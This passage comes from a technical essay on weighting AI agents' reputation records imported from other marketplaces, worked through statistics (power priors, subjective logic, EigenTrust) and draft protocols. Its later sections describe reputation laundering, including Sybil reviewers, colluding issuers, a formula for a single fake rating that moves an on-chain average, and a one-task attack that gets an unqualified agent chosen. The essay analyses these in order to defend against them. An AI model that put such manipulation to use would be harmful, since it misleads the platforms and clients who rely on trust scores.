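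estimate = (6 + 47w) / (10 + 50w).

| Evidence weight (w) | Outside tasks counted | Estimated success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.77 | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.84 | 6 points |
| 1 | 50 | 0.88 | 4 points |

The agent reaches the bar when the estimate equals 0.8. Then 6 + 47w = 8 + 40w, so w = 2/7, or about 0.29. At that weight, the fifty outside tasks count as much as about 14 local ones, so the receiver should admit the agent if it thinks they are worth more than that.

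Trusting the source less now moves the estimate towards 60%, whether the agent's record is good or bad. An agent with 3 successes and 47 failures gets an estimate of 15% if its record counts in full (w = 1), 33% if w is 0.2 and 60% if w is 0. Multiplying its 6% success rate by 0.5 instead would give 3%, so trusting the source less would make the receiver more certain that the agent is bad.

The formula can also be written as

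estimate = 0.60 + 0.34 × 50w / (10 + 50w).

In this form it resembles AIP-3's rule, since 0.34 is the gap between the agent's success rate and a newcomer's, but here the discount depends on the length of the record. With w = 0.2, a record of fifty tasks closes half the gap. At the same success rate, a record of five tasks would close an eleventh of it, and one of 500 would close ten elevenths.

The receiver still needs to translate the score before discounting it. The table assumes that the agent's 94% needs no translation, but converting it by percentile gave about 75%, or 37.5 successes in fifty tasks. Even if all fifty tasks count in full, the estimate is only (6 + 37.5) / 60, or 0.73, so no value of w gets the agent over the bar.

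### The same method in clinical trials

Statisticians call this method a power prior. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000 for studies that can use data from an earlier study. If the agent's true success rate is p, the probability of its record is proportional to p⁴⁷(1 − p)³. Raising this to the power w multiplies both exponents by w, giving the discounted counts 47w and 3w. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the same result for patients who either respond to a treatment or don't.

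*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the weight w much as the table above does. An old study with n patients adds w × n patients to the new one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* keeps w between 0 and 1 because counting old data more heavily than new data generally makes no sense. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for a low weight. The old and new studies may differ, and a very large old study can outweigh a small new one. Both reasons apply to an agent that arrives with thousands of tasks from another marketplace.

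The main criticism of power priors is that the weight, w, is hard to choose. One response is to estimate w along with the model's other parameters. *From priors to performance* (2026) calls this a normalized power prior. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) cites proofs of two weaknesses in this approach. The approach discounts old data even when they agree perfectly with the new data, and if the two differ at all, the estimated weight tends to zero as the data accumulate. Reznik considers the second result correct behaviour, because a very small share of a very large record can still be several tasks' worth of evidence.

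If an applicant has no local results, the receiver has nothing to compare the old record with, so it has to learn the record's weight from other agents.

### Learning the discount from other agents

*An efficient and versatile approach to trust and reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) presents a two-level model called HABIT that does this. The lower level estimates each agent's behaviour separately for each observer, with more uncertainty where the observer has seen little. The upper level describes how these estimates are related across agents. It might show, for example, that agents with a 94% success rate with the issuer usually succeed about 70% of the time with the receiver.

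When a new agent arrives with a record from that issuer, the receiver uses the relationship between known agents' old and local results to forecast the new agent's local success rate, so nobody has to choose a discount. The forecast follows the record if those results are closely related and stays near the group average if they are unrelated. The group average is also the forecast for an agent with no record.

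Like BLADE, the method by Regan and colleagues, HABIT learns how a source grades. Teacy and colleagues point out that an ordinary discount factor would treat a consistent difference in grading as unreliability.

In simulations, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE. When the known agents' behaviour gave no information about the new agent, HABIT did no worse than a program that ignored all the evidence. Teacy and colleagues also tested HABIT on data from real web servers. In the simulations, though, the new agents came from the same population as the agents used for training. A receiver can't be sure this is true when operators choose which agents to move.

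HABIT also needs agents that both the issuer and the receiver have observed. One version makes little use of reputation when there are few such agents with long histories. Another version works better in that case, but takes more computation and assumes that old and local results are linearly related.

### Choose the weight from measured results

A receiver with a few dozen shared agents can choose w without a full hierarchical model. In the earlier example with 40 shared agents, old records had a correlation of 0.5 with local success, and the forecast for the code-review agent was 67.5%. That is halfway between a newcomer's 60% and the agent's translated rate of 75%. The weight that closes half the gap for a record of fifty tasks is 0.2:

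(6 + 0.2 × 37.5) / (10 + 0.2 × 50) = 13.5/20 = 0.675.

The same weight works for a weaker agent. An old success rate of 78% is one standard deviation below that marketplace's average and translates to 45%. With w = 0.2, the estimate is 10.5/20, or 52.5%, which matches the prediction from the straight line through the 40 agents' results.

Without translation, the receiver would need a weight of about 0.06 to get 67.5% for the code-review agent. The same weight would give the weaker agent an estimate of 64%, making it look better than a newcomer even though it was below average in its old marketplace.

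The receiver could simply use the forecast from the line, but w expresses the old record as a number of tasks, so the receiver can later add local ones. Using w here overstates the receiver's certainty, though. Ten imagined tasks and ten borrowed ones imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, while the measured forecasts had a typical error of 13.

For issuers with few shared agents, the receiver can adapt a method from *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of how trials use several older studies. The method gives each study its own weight but draws all the weights from a common distribution, so a study with little evidence of its own gets a weight closer to the others'.

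### Longer records need smaller weights

A single weight can still give a very long record too much influence. With w = 0.2, a record of 5,000 tasks counts as 1,000 local ones. If the agent behaves differently in the two environments, the extra tasks only make the receiver more certain of the wrong rate.

Reznik works out the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For success rates it is

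w = 1 / (1 + 2nD).

Here n is the number of old tasks and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the old success rate, p₀, is from the new one, p:

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)).

If the rates are the same, D is zero and the old record counts in full. Otherwise it counts as at most 1/(2D) tasks of evidence, however long it is. The table applies the formula to an agent with a true success rate of 94% in its old environment.

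| True success rate in the new environment | Best w for 50 old tasks | Tasks counted | Most that any record can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1 | 50 | No limit |
| 90% | 0.49 | 25 | 49 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Reznik checked the formula against exact calculations. With an old rate of 30% and a new rate of 50%, the formula gives each old observation a weight of 0.108 if there are 50 of them and 0.006 if there are 1,000. The 50 then count as 5.4 new observations and the 1,000 as 6, so twenty times as much old data adds less evidence than one new observation. The exact best weights were about a tenth lower.

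The receiver doesn't know the agent's success rate in the new environment, so it can use the typical difference between success rates in the two environments for agents that have worked in both. The figures in the table are only a guide, because the formula assumes a receiver that otherwise knows almost nothing, and the code-review receiver already has ten imagined tasks.

Reznik thinks a rough value of D is often good enough because predictions are only slightly worse when the weight is close to the best one. Using twice the best weight adds about 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit) to the total prediction error. By the same formula, a weight ten times too large adds about 3.3 nats and one ten times too small adds about 0.7, so it is safer to guess low. But a change in weight that barely affects prediction can reverse an admission decision. With the untranslated record, a weight of 0.2 gives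 an estimate of 0.77, which is below the bar, and a weight of 0.4 gives 0.83, which is above it.

### Give related work more weight

A receiver that wants a code reviewer has reason to count old code reviews more heavily than old token scans. Suppose 20 of the agent's fifty tasks were reviews and 30 were scans, and the receiver sets w at 0.5 for reviews and 0.1 for scans. If all three failures were scans, the estimate is

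(6 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 27) / (10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 30) = 18.7/23 = 0.81.

If all three were reviews, it is 17.5/23, or 0.76. A weight of 0.5 for everything gives 0.84 in both cases.

AIP-3 lets a server raise its trust factor, for example from 0.5 to 0.7, when the agent's types of work include the one it is applying for. The sample agent would then start at 1196 instead of 1140. The higher factor applies to the whole rating, so an agent applying for code review gets the same increase whether it has done one review and 49 token scans or fifty reviews.

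Sorting tasks into types works poorly when the types overlap. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026), a preprint from the company Robutler, compares the text of interactions instead. Each agent has a reputation vector, a list of numbers whose direction represents its fields of expertise and whose length represents how much reputation it has. An agent gains reputation when well-regarded agents use its services, much as a web page gains rank in Google's PageRank when important pages link to it. The text of each interaction is also converted to a vector, which determines how much reputation passes and in which fields. A respected medical agent passes on more reputation when it asks another agent a medical question than when it asks a legal one.

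An optional gate reduces the transfer further when the topic is outside the sender's field. In the gate's simpler form, the receiver multiplies the transfer by exp(−λ sin²θ), where θ is the angle between the topic and the sender's reputation and λ sets how strict the gate is. If the topic and reputation match, the gate leaves the transfer unchanged. If they are unrelated, it lets through 37% of the transfer when λ is 1 and less than 1% when λ is 5.

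Seliuchenko tested the gate on 50 agents in eight fields with ten search queries and measured how many of the top five results had the right main field.

| Setting | Share of results in the right field |
|---|---|
| No gate | 68% |
| λ = 1 | 76% |
| λ = 5 | 72% |

The strict gate did worse than the moderate one because, according to Seliuchenko, it blocked legitimate transfers between fields. This fits the idea that related work deserves partial credit, but the evidence is thin. There were ten queries with five results each, so the improvement from 68% to 76% is four of 50 results. Without a gate, increasing the number of interactions with readable text from 70 to 156 helped slightly more, raising the share from 68% to 78%.

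The test also didn't measure whether the agents did good work or how they performed after a move. TrustFlow treats reputation from other platforms as a separate term, and the network operator sets its weight. A receiver can compare topics by their text, as TrustFlow does, but it still has to measure how much an old task on a related topic should count.

### Reduce the weight of old tasks

Evidence loses value with age if the agent or the work has changed since. The receiver should therefore apply the discount to the date of each task, which neither draft does. Suppose the code-review agent completed 28 of its first 30 tasks six months ago and 19 of its last 20 this week. The receiver sets w at 0.5 for new evidence and halves it every 90 days, so the older tasks have a weight of 0.125. The estimate is

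(6 + 0.5 × 19 + 0.125 × 28) / (10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.125 × 30) = 19/23.75 = 0.80.

The agent is now exactly at the bar, where the undated record put it at 0.84.

A gradual discount works badly when the agent's model changes. Tasks done just before the change count too much, and older tasks done by a version that is still running count too little. If the receiver knows the version dates, it should use them and keep the gradual discount for slow changes in the work itself.

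There is no reason to lower w as local results come in, because each new local task already reduces the old record's share of the total. Reznik shows that also shrinking w over time would count this effect twice. This result holds when the difference between the two environments is constant. If the agent's behaviour is drifting, older local tasks should lose weight too.

### Use judgement when there are no shared agents

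A receiver that has never admitted an agent from the old marketplace has to rely on people who know both kinds of work to set the weight, w. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* notes that the weight can be difficult to elicit. Few reviewers could say whether w should be 0.2 or 0.3. An easier question is how many local tasks would be as informative as the agent's fifty outside tasks. An answer of ten gives a weight of 10/50, or 0.2.

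The receiver can simplify the question further by first calculating how large w must be for the agent to qualify. The code-review agent qualifies if w is above 0.29, so the experts only have to say whether its old record is worth more or less than 14 local tasks. They should answer separately, before they know which answer would admit the agent.

The experts' answers will differ, so the receiver should calculate the estimate across the whole range of their answers. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does this for medical data by comparing results with discounts of 0%, 50% and 100%. For the code-review agent, those discounts give estimates of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60. If the experts' weights run from 0.1 to 0.4, the estimate runs from 0.71 to 0.83, and the decision depends on which expert the receiver believes.

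A short test can make the experts' disagreement over the weight matter less. When the agent got 18 of 20 test reviews right, it needed only slight credit for its old record. If it gets 17 right and still runs the version that earned the record, the record needs a weight above about 0.14. The experts then have to agree only that the fifty old tasks together are worth more than about seven local ones.

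## Combine several issuers and chains of issuers

A receiver that knows nothing about the code-review agent's old marketplace may have a partner that knows something about it. The agent may also bring records from several issuers. Extra sources can improve the receiver's estimate only if they add new evidence.

### When trust can pass through an intermediary

Suppose the receiver trusts partner B, and B trusts marketplace C, where the agent earned its record. *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity* (Jøsang and Pope, 2005) defines requirements that such a chain must meet. They are based on the distinction between functional and referral trust, which *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) explains. Functional trust is confidence that a party can do a job itself, and referral trust is confidence in its recommendations. A chain is valid only if its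 last link is functional trust and all the earlier links are referral trust.

B may do excellent code reviews without being able to tell a careful marketplace from a careless one. Good experience with B's reviews therefore gives the receiver no reason to accept B's opinion of C. The receiver needs to know how well the agents B recommended earlier have performed.

A recommendation also applies only to the kind of work it is based on. If B has taken only token scanners from C, it knows little about C's code reviews. And if B only repeats C's own claims, the receiver learns nothing more by asking B.

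### Factors along a path

*KTP-Federation* lets trust pass through intermediaries in three kinds of network.

| Network | Rule for the trust factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh of separate partnerships | Multiply the factors along each path and use the path with the highest result | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Hub with one central environment | Members trust the hub at 1.0 and one another through it | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 |
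| Hierarchy of parents and children | Parents and children trust each other at 1.0, a parent decides how far its children trust one another, and trust between branches goes through a common ancestor | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 between branches |

Multiplying the factors along a chain makes sense if each factor is the probability that an environment's reports are reliable and the environments' errors are independent. Two factors of 0.9 then give an 81% chance that the whole chain is reliable. But the parties to this scheme negotiate the factors, so the product can't be read as that probability.

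Perkins also lists limited transitivity among the draft's principles: if A trusts B and B trusts C, A does "not automatically" trust C. A summary of the draft makes an exception for trust that someone has explicitly configured. A hub agreement arguably meets that condition, because the sample has a setting that routes trust between members through the hub. The sample mesh agreement lists only direct partners, but the mesh rules also produce a factor for everyone those partners trust. The draft's two-step limit applies to the spread of later rewards and penalties, not to paths, so a path of five steps at 0.95 each still gives a factor of 0.77.

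Choosing the highest path favors the most generous partner. In the sample mesh, a university trusts a research partner at 0.95 and a start-up at 0.70. Suppose the research partner trusts the start-up at 0.90. The path through the partner then gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is higher than the 0.70 the university negotiated with the start-up. The rules call for the direct factor on a direct path and the highest factor when there are several paths, so it's unclear which applies here. With the higher factor, an agent that scores 85 at the start-up would arrive at the university with about 73 instead of about 60.

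When the result is the highest factor across paths, an extra path can raise it but never lower it. If the factors on different paths have independent errors of about 0.1, the highest of three is too high by about 0.08 on average, and the highest of ten by about 0.15. It would be safer to use the direct factor when there is one, and otherwise the factor from the path whose past recommendations were most accurate.

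Full trust through a hub removes the discount. One division of a company would accept another division's agents at their full scores without having looked at the work behind them. Common ownership may justify sharing security checks, but it doesn't make the two divisions' tasks alike. Oddly, the rules for hierarchies also let a parent set the factor between two of its children at 0.5 while environments in different branches trust each other at 1.0.

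### Turn doubt about the issuer into uncertainty

Jøsang's subjective logic offers a better way to discount a report. It expresses an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate, the probability the receiver would assume without evidence. After s successes and f failures, the opinion is

belief = s / (s + f + 2), disbelief = f / (s + f + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (s + f + 2).

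The code-review agent's 47 successes and 3 failures give a belief of 0.904, a disbelief of 0.058 and an uncertainty of 0.038. Suppose the receiver's opinion of the issuer as a reporter is belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. It discounts the issuer's opinion of the agent with a formula that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) restates:

- belief = 0.7 × 0.904 = 0.633
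- disbelief = 0.7 × 0.058 = 0.040
- uncertainty = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.038 = 0.327

The expected success rate is the belief plus the base rate's share of the uncertainty, or 0.633 + 0.6 × 0.327 = 0.83.

The receiver's disbelief in the issuer becomes uncertainty about the agent, because an unreliable issuer's report is not evidence for or against the agent. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) calls this rule "uncertainty favouring". If the receiver had no belief in the issuer, its estimate for the agent would be 0.60, the same as for any newcomer.

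The result of 0.83 is above the bar of 0.8, but this depends on the 2 in the formulas. The discounted estimate always equals

0.7 × (estimate with full credit) + 0.3 × 0.6.

With the constant set to 2, full credit gives an estimate of 0.93, because the method adds only two imagined tasks to the record. With the ten imagined tasks that fit this receiver's newcomers, full credit gives 0.88 and the discounted estimate is 0.798, just below the bar. Škorić and colleagues show that any positive constant can replace the 2, and that the right one depends on the context. A receiver that has measured how much its newcomers vary should use its own constant.

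The formula also works for chains. If the receiver's belief in a partner is 0.7, and the partner's belief in the issuer is 0.7, the combined belief is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With ten imagined tasks, the estimate for the agent is then 0.74. Each further intermediary moves the estimate closer to 0.60, whereas KTP-Federation's multiplication moves the agent's score towards zero.

Škorić and colleagues found that the discounting rule is flawed because its result depends on how the issuer divides the record into files. With the constant 2 again, suppose the issuer sends one file with 24 successes and 1 failure and another with 23 successes and 2 failures. If the receiver discounts each file and then adds them, its estimate is 0.87, because it has used its trust in the issuer twice. It should add the files first and then discount the total, which gives 0.83.

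Their version instead multiplies the evidence, as the evidence weight w does, so splitting a record doesn't change the result. They also object that the original rule discards most of a long record. With a belief of 0.7 in the issuer, even an endless record counts for only about 4.7 tasks. That seems less of a fault when the record comes from a different environment, since extra tasks there can't correct for the difference between the environments.

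### One score for everyone

EigenTrust computes one score for each agent that every receiver uses, whereas with subjective logic each receiver forms its own opinion of the agent. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each participant divides a total of 1 among the others according to its experience with them. The algorithm then repeatedly adds up the shares each participant receives, giving more weight to shares from trusted participants, until the totals settle. Kamvar and Schlosser's patent, *Method and system for reputation management in peer-to-peer networks*, describes the final values as the left principal eigenvector of the matrix of normalised local trust values.

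Suppose marketplace A splits its trust equally between B and C, B gives all its trust to C, and C gives all its trust to A. The values settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A does well although only C trusts it, because C is well trusted and gives A all its trust.

According to Škorić and colleagues, methods of this kind usually assume that participants who behave honestly also rate honestly, which is often false. A marketplace can serve its clients well and still grade its own agents leniently. Making each participant's ratings add up to 1 also hides how much evidence is behind them. A client that has hired only one agent gives that agent a rating of 1 whether it has left one good review or 500. AIGEN Protocol chose not to use a global score in AIP-3 because issuers come and go, and it considers such a score too fragile when an issuer disappears. A global score also ignores differences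 in the receivers' tasks.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system that does not assume that raters are honest. Each agent rates its peers separately as workers and as reporters. An agent accepts a report about a third agent if it trusts the reporter or if the report is close enough to its own view, then adds the reported counts at a reduced weight.

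In one test, RAPS answered multiple-choice exam questions with five agents, three of which gave deliberately misleading reasoning. It got 83.0% right with the reputation mechanism and 33.3% without it. The agents also checked each other's work directly, so the test doesn't show how much the second-hand reports contributed.

Comparing reports with the receiver's own view works badly for agents new to the receiver. The receiver expects 60% success and the issuer reports 94%. By the RAPS formula, that gap is about 2.1 standard deviations, so a receiver that rejected gaps above 2 would discard the agent's record because it was so much better than expected. The same test would accept a report from an issuer that exaggerated only a little.

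### The same fifty tasks counted twice

Suppose the old marketplace certifies the agent's fifty tasks, and an agency that supplied the agent certifies the same fifty. The receiver gives each certificate an evidence weight of 0.2. One certificate gives an estimate of 0.77. Adding both gives

(6 + 9.4 + 9.4) / (10 + 10 + 10) = 24.8/30 = 0.83,

which is above the bar, although the agent has done no extra work. With five such certificates, the fifty tasks would count as much as fifty local ones.

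Škorić and colleagues call two observations independent if knowing one doesn't change the probability of the other. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for an agent's record, because one success makes the next more likely when nobody knows how good the agent is. The beta model only needs results to be independent once the success rate is fixed. Two files can meet this condition only if they cover different tasks, whether they come from one issuer or two.

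How opinions are combined should therefore depend on what evidence they share. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for tracing trust through neural networks, chooses among several methods based on whether the sources are correlated or independent. For agents' records, the receiver can add the counts from reports about different tasks and average reports about the same tasks.

A second certificate still has some value if its issuer did its own grading of the work. It reduces doubt about the first issuer, so the receiver might raise the weight of the record from 0.2 to 0.25, which gives an estimate of 0.79. But fifty tasks should never count for more than fifty, however many issuers confirm them.

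The receiver can detect overlap between two issuers' records only if the records identify each task. Suppose each issuer certifies fifty tasks, and the agent's success rate is 94% regardless of how many tasks appear in both records. At a weight of 0.2, the agent needs 72 different tasks to qualify, so it qualifies if the records share at most 28. AIP-3's attestations give only totals, so the receiver cannot tell how many tasks are shared.

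AIP-3's settlement receipts are more useful here because each covers a single task and includes a transaction reference once the server has sent the payment. Two servers may number the same task differently, but the payment reference should match. The fingerprint of the work is less reliable because any small change to the file changes it. Without identifiers, the cautious choice is to assume the two issuers are certifying the same tasks and count only one record.

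Recommendations can overlap too. If two partners vouch for a marketplace after reading the same audit, the receiver has one audit's worth of evidence. In *Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang, Pope and Hayward (2006) simplify networks of recommendations by removing the most uncertain paths. Škorić and colleagues object that removing links discards information. However, *Optimal trust network analysis with subjective logic* reports equal results in a simulation for this method and one that needs no simplification, so the loss may be small.

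Issuers can also share a weakness even when their tasks differ. If both use automated tests that miss the same faults, both will overrate the agent, and more tasks from either won't correct the error. The receiver should then limit the combined weight of the two records.

### Averaging attestations

When an agent presents several attestations, AIP-3 discounts each one for its issuer and age, then averages the results. Suppose the code-review agent has a rating of 1420 from one server and 1200 from another. Both files are new and the trust factor is 0.5. The first file alone gives a starting rating of 1210, and the two together give

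1000 + (210 + 100) / 2 = 1155.

The operator does best to show only the higher rating, even though the other is also above a newcomer's 1000. Adding an old file reduces the starting rating more. If the second file also showed 1420 but was about to expire, the starting rating would fall from 1210 to about 1105.

Averaging prevents double counting, because two equally fresh files with the same rating give the same result as one. But it also gives the agent no credit for a second set of fifty tasks. AIP-3 lets servers give more weight to longer records or higher earnings, but any rating below the best one still pulls the average down.

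Adding up evidence from several issuers gives operators less reason to hide records. Suppose a second issuer reports 45 successes and 5 failures on different tasks. At a weight of 0.2, adding this record raises the estimate from 0.77 to 0.81, even though its 90% success rate is lower than the first record's 94%. The operator gains only by hiding records with a success rate below the receiver's current estimate. To look for such records, the receiver can ask every issuer it trusts for an attestation on the agent's address, although an AIP-3 server may first require proof that the agent owns the address.

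### Extra signatures

KTP-Federation gives more weight to attestations signed by more than one environment. The receiver multiplies an attestation's basic weight by the average trust factor of the signers and by a bonus of 1.0 for one signature, 1.2 for two and 1.5 for three or more. Another part of the draft gives a different rule, which takes 20% off for a single signature and gives full weight to two or more.

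The bonus can decide whether the code-review agent gets in. If the receiver applies it to an evidence weight of 0.2, two signatures raise the weight to 0.24 and the estimate to 0.785. Three raise the weight to 0.30 and the estimate to 0.804, just above the threshold for admission. The extra signers don't need to be well trusted. One signer with a trust factor of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 0.9, and adding two signers at 0.5 raises it to 0.95.

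A bonus for additional signatures is reasonable if the signers checked the work independently. If each has a 10% chance of approving a false record, two independent signers both approve it only 1% of the time, but the chance stays at 10% if the second signs whatever the first signed. In KTP-Federation's standard case, the second signature comes from the environment the agent is moving to, which may have seen none of the agent's earlier tasks. Each signer should therefore state which tasks it checked, and the receiver should give a bonus only for those tasks.

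### Competing issuers and credit ratings

AGTP-TRUST, the draft that grades how well an agent's identity has been established, also describes a market for trust scores. In June 2026, Hood added a comparison with credit rating. Bureaus such as Experian, Equifax and TransUnion collect evidence from many sources and apply their own formulas, so they may score the same person differently, and lenders choose which score to believe. Hood invites these bureaus and new firms to score agents in the same way. The draft standardises the agent's identifier, the evidence and the format of the score, but lets each issuer choose its own formula.

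The current version of Hood's draft doesn't give issuers a way to compete. An agent's score must be in its signed identity document, which names one issuer, and receivers must not rely on scores from other channels. Hood leaves separate score documents, a method for combining issuers' scores and a federation of issuers to later versions. Yet Hood also suggests accepting scores from several independent issuers as one protection against a compromised issuer.

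A receiver that did get two scores would find them hard to combine. A score of 0.78 doesn't show how many tasks it is based on. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a score of 0.5 could belong to an unknown agent or to one with a long, mixed record. If two issuers draw on the same logs, their scores may also agree just because they counted the same tasks.

The comparison with credit has limits. Lenders report missed payments whether or not the borrower wants them to, repaying one loan is much like repaying another, and the borrower remains the same person. A receiver can't assume any of this about an agent's record.

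Hood doesn't specify who pays the issuer. Lenders usually pay for consumer credit reports, so a bureau whose scores predict badly risks losing customers. In the bond market, the borrower usually pays for its own rating and can choose the agency, which gives agencies a reason to be generous. Operators could easily end up paying for their agents' scores in the same way, because they need good scores to get work. Hood recommends that issuers publish their methods and weightings, which would make leniency easier to spot, but also treats the formula as the issuer's intellectual property.

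A receiver can pay for scores itself. Alternatively, it can compare each issuer's scores with the local results of agents it has already admitted, and rely on the issuer whose scores best predict those results, regardless of who paid for the scores.

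## Prevent reputation laundering

*Reputation laundering* means earning or faking a good record where that is easy and using it where a good record is hard to earn. A receiver that discounts a record from another environment usually still assumes that the agent had to work for it. A discount that suits honest agents, who have completed a limited number of tasks, can fail against someone who fakes enough tasks to offset it.

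If the code-review agent's 47 successes and 3 failures were laundered, they could have come about in four ways:

- **Easy tasks.** The agent really did the fifty reviews, but they were trivial, and its operator is now applying for hard ones.
- **Fake reviewers.** The operator controls the clients who rated the agent. Using Sybil identities like these to distort a score is called a Sybil attack.
- **A colluding issuer.** The marketplace signed false totals, for a fee or because the operator owns it.
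- **Re-export.** The agent brought its score from a third environment, and the issuer certified it as though the agent had earned it there.

Buying an identity with a good record has the same effect, but the receiver can catch that by checking who owns the agent. In all four cases above, the issuer's signature is valid and the applicant holds the right key.

### What a fake review costs

The ERC-8004 registries show how cheap the second route can be. The contract returns a plain average and accepts almost any number, so one record is enough to move an agent's score anywhere. Xiong and colleagues give the value it needs. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

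(n + 1)t − nm

brings the average to t. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 60 reaches 90 with one rating of 690. The formula works downwards too. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would take it to zero.

A receiver can ignore ratings above 100. The attacker then needs n(t − m) / (100 − t) top ratings, rounded up, which is 60 for the agent with 20 ratings. But few agents on these registries have that many ratings. If we count only ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needs one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer.

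| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row counts feedback whose accompanying file cites neither a payment nor a task. Reviewers might have paid without citing the payment, so the researchers also looked for payments on Base, where only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 payments use. The others may have paid another way or used a free service, but a receiver can't distinguish them from reviewers who never interacted with the agent using the public record alone.

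The median Base agent with traceable income had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a fake record. An attack costs little compared with that income, but an agent's past income isn't the attacker's profit, and Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether manipulated scores led anyone to lose money.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account can't do anything until someone sends it money for fees. Xiong and colleagues found the first account to fund each reviewer, then that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder at any step, including reviewers on different blockchains.

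Shared funding is a reasonable clue, but it can flag unrelated accounts and miss related ones. Two strangers may have the same first funder because they withdrew money from the same exchange or because a platform paid their first fees. The study gives no false-positive rate, so its percentages are best read as shares of suspicious reviewers. An attacker can avoid the flag by funding each account from a different source.

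The method also leaves out funders that are smart contracts, although one of the clearest campaigns in the study used one. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewer accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Even if many other flagged reviewers are innocent, most of the feedback on that chain came from this one group.

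Not all of this activity was meant to make agents look good. The BNB group's most common score was 70, and among agents there with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged records lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points. Automated accounts may simply have been filling the registry. The activity on Ethereum looks more like laundering. Flagged reviewers there had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a client is most likely to hire. Among those that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged records raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points.

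Xiong and colleagues want verifiable links between identities, and they want each chain's own reputation to be reliable before anyone carries it to another chain. Otherwise, manipulation will spread from the weakest chain to the rest. An attacker who can choose where to build a record will choose Base over Ethereum because each review costs about a twentieth as much there. A receiver that treats records from both chains equally is therefore no better protected against manipulation than Base is.

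### When success at one skill counts towards another

Fake reviewers are unnecessary if an agent can earn a real record on easy work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study this route for a platform that assigns each task to whichever agent looks best at the skill it needs. An agent may have done only a few tasks of that kind, so the platform borrows evidence from related skills:

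estimate = Σ (weight × tasks × success rate) / Σ (weight × tasks), summed over skills.

Tasks in the skill itself have a weight of 1. Tasks in a related skill have a weight of β, which serves the same purpose as the evidence weight w. Suppose an agent has succeeded at one of two tasks in a bill-splitting app and 18 of 20 in a payment app. With β = 0.1, its estimate for bill-splitting is (1 + 1.8) / (2 + 2), or 0.70, compared with 0.50 from the two bill-splitting tasks alone.

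Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills to see when it helps to borrow evidence from one skill to judge another. They measured regret, the average gap in true ability between the best agent for a task and the one the platform chose. Borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107 when agents differed widely, those good at one skill tended to be good at related ones, and each agent had done one task per skill. The advantage disappeared as direct evidence accumulated. When agents were much alike, one overall score worked well enough. When skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight led to worse choices, and the platform chose better if it based the weight on how closely agents' results on the two skills were correlated.

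In another simulation, the measured success of laundering rose from 0 to 0.34 as the weight given to borrowed reputation increased. A weight of 0.1 was enough to get nearly all the benefit to honest choices, lowering regret from 0.160 to 0.109.

They then analyzed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in everyday apps. On 168 tasks, the best single agent had an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010. These gains may be partly luck, because the comparison uses the same results to pick the best agents and to score them. It also measures the value of keeping separate scores for each app, not the value of borrowing scores from other apps.

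### One easy task can be enough

For the attack, Xia and Wang added a fictitious agent to the AppWorld data. It had a perfect record in a note-taking app and had never attempted a phone task. Honest agents' results on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing between them seemed justified. The platform rated the fictitious agent above every honest one and gave it the phone tasks. It couldn't do them, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

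The attack needs only one note-taking task. With B such tasks, a success rate of 1 and no phone tasks, the estimate is

βB × 1 / βB = 1.

The weight and the number of tasks both cancel, so reducing either makes no difference unless it reaches zero. Proof that the tasks took place also doesn't help, because the agent may really have done them.

Xia and Wang gave the attacker a limited budget of easy tasks and identities and compared five ways of spending it:

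| Attacker | Record | Result without a special defence |
|---|---|---|
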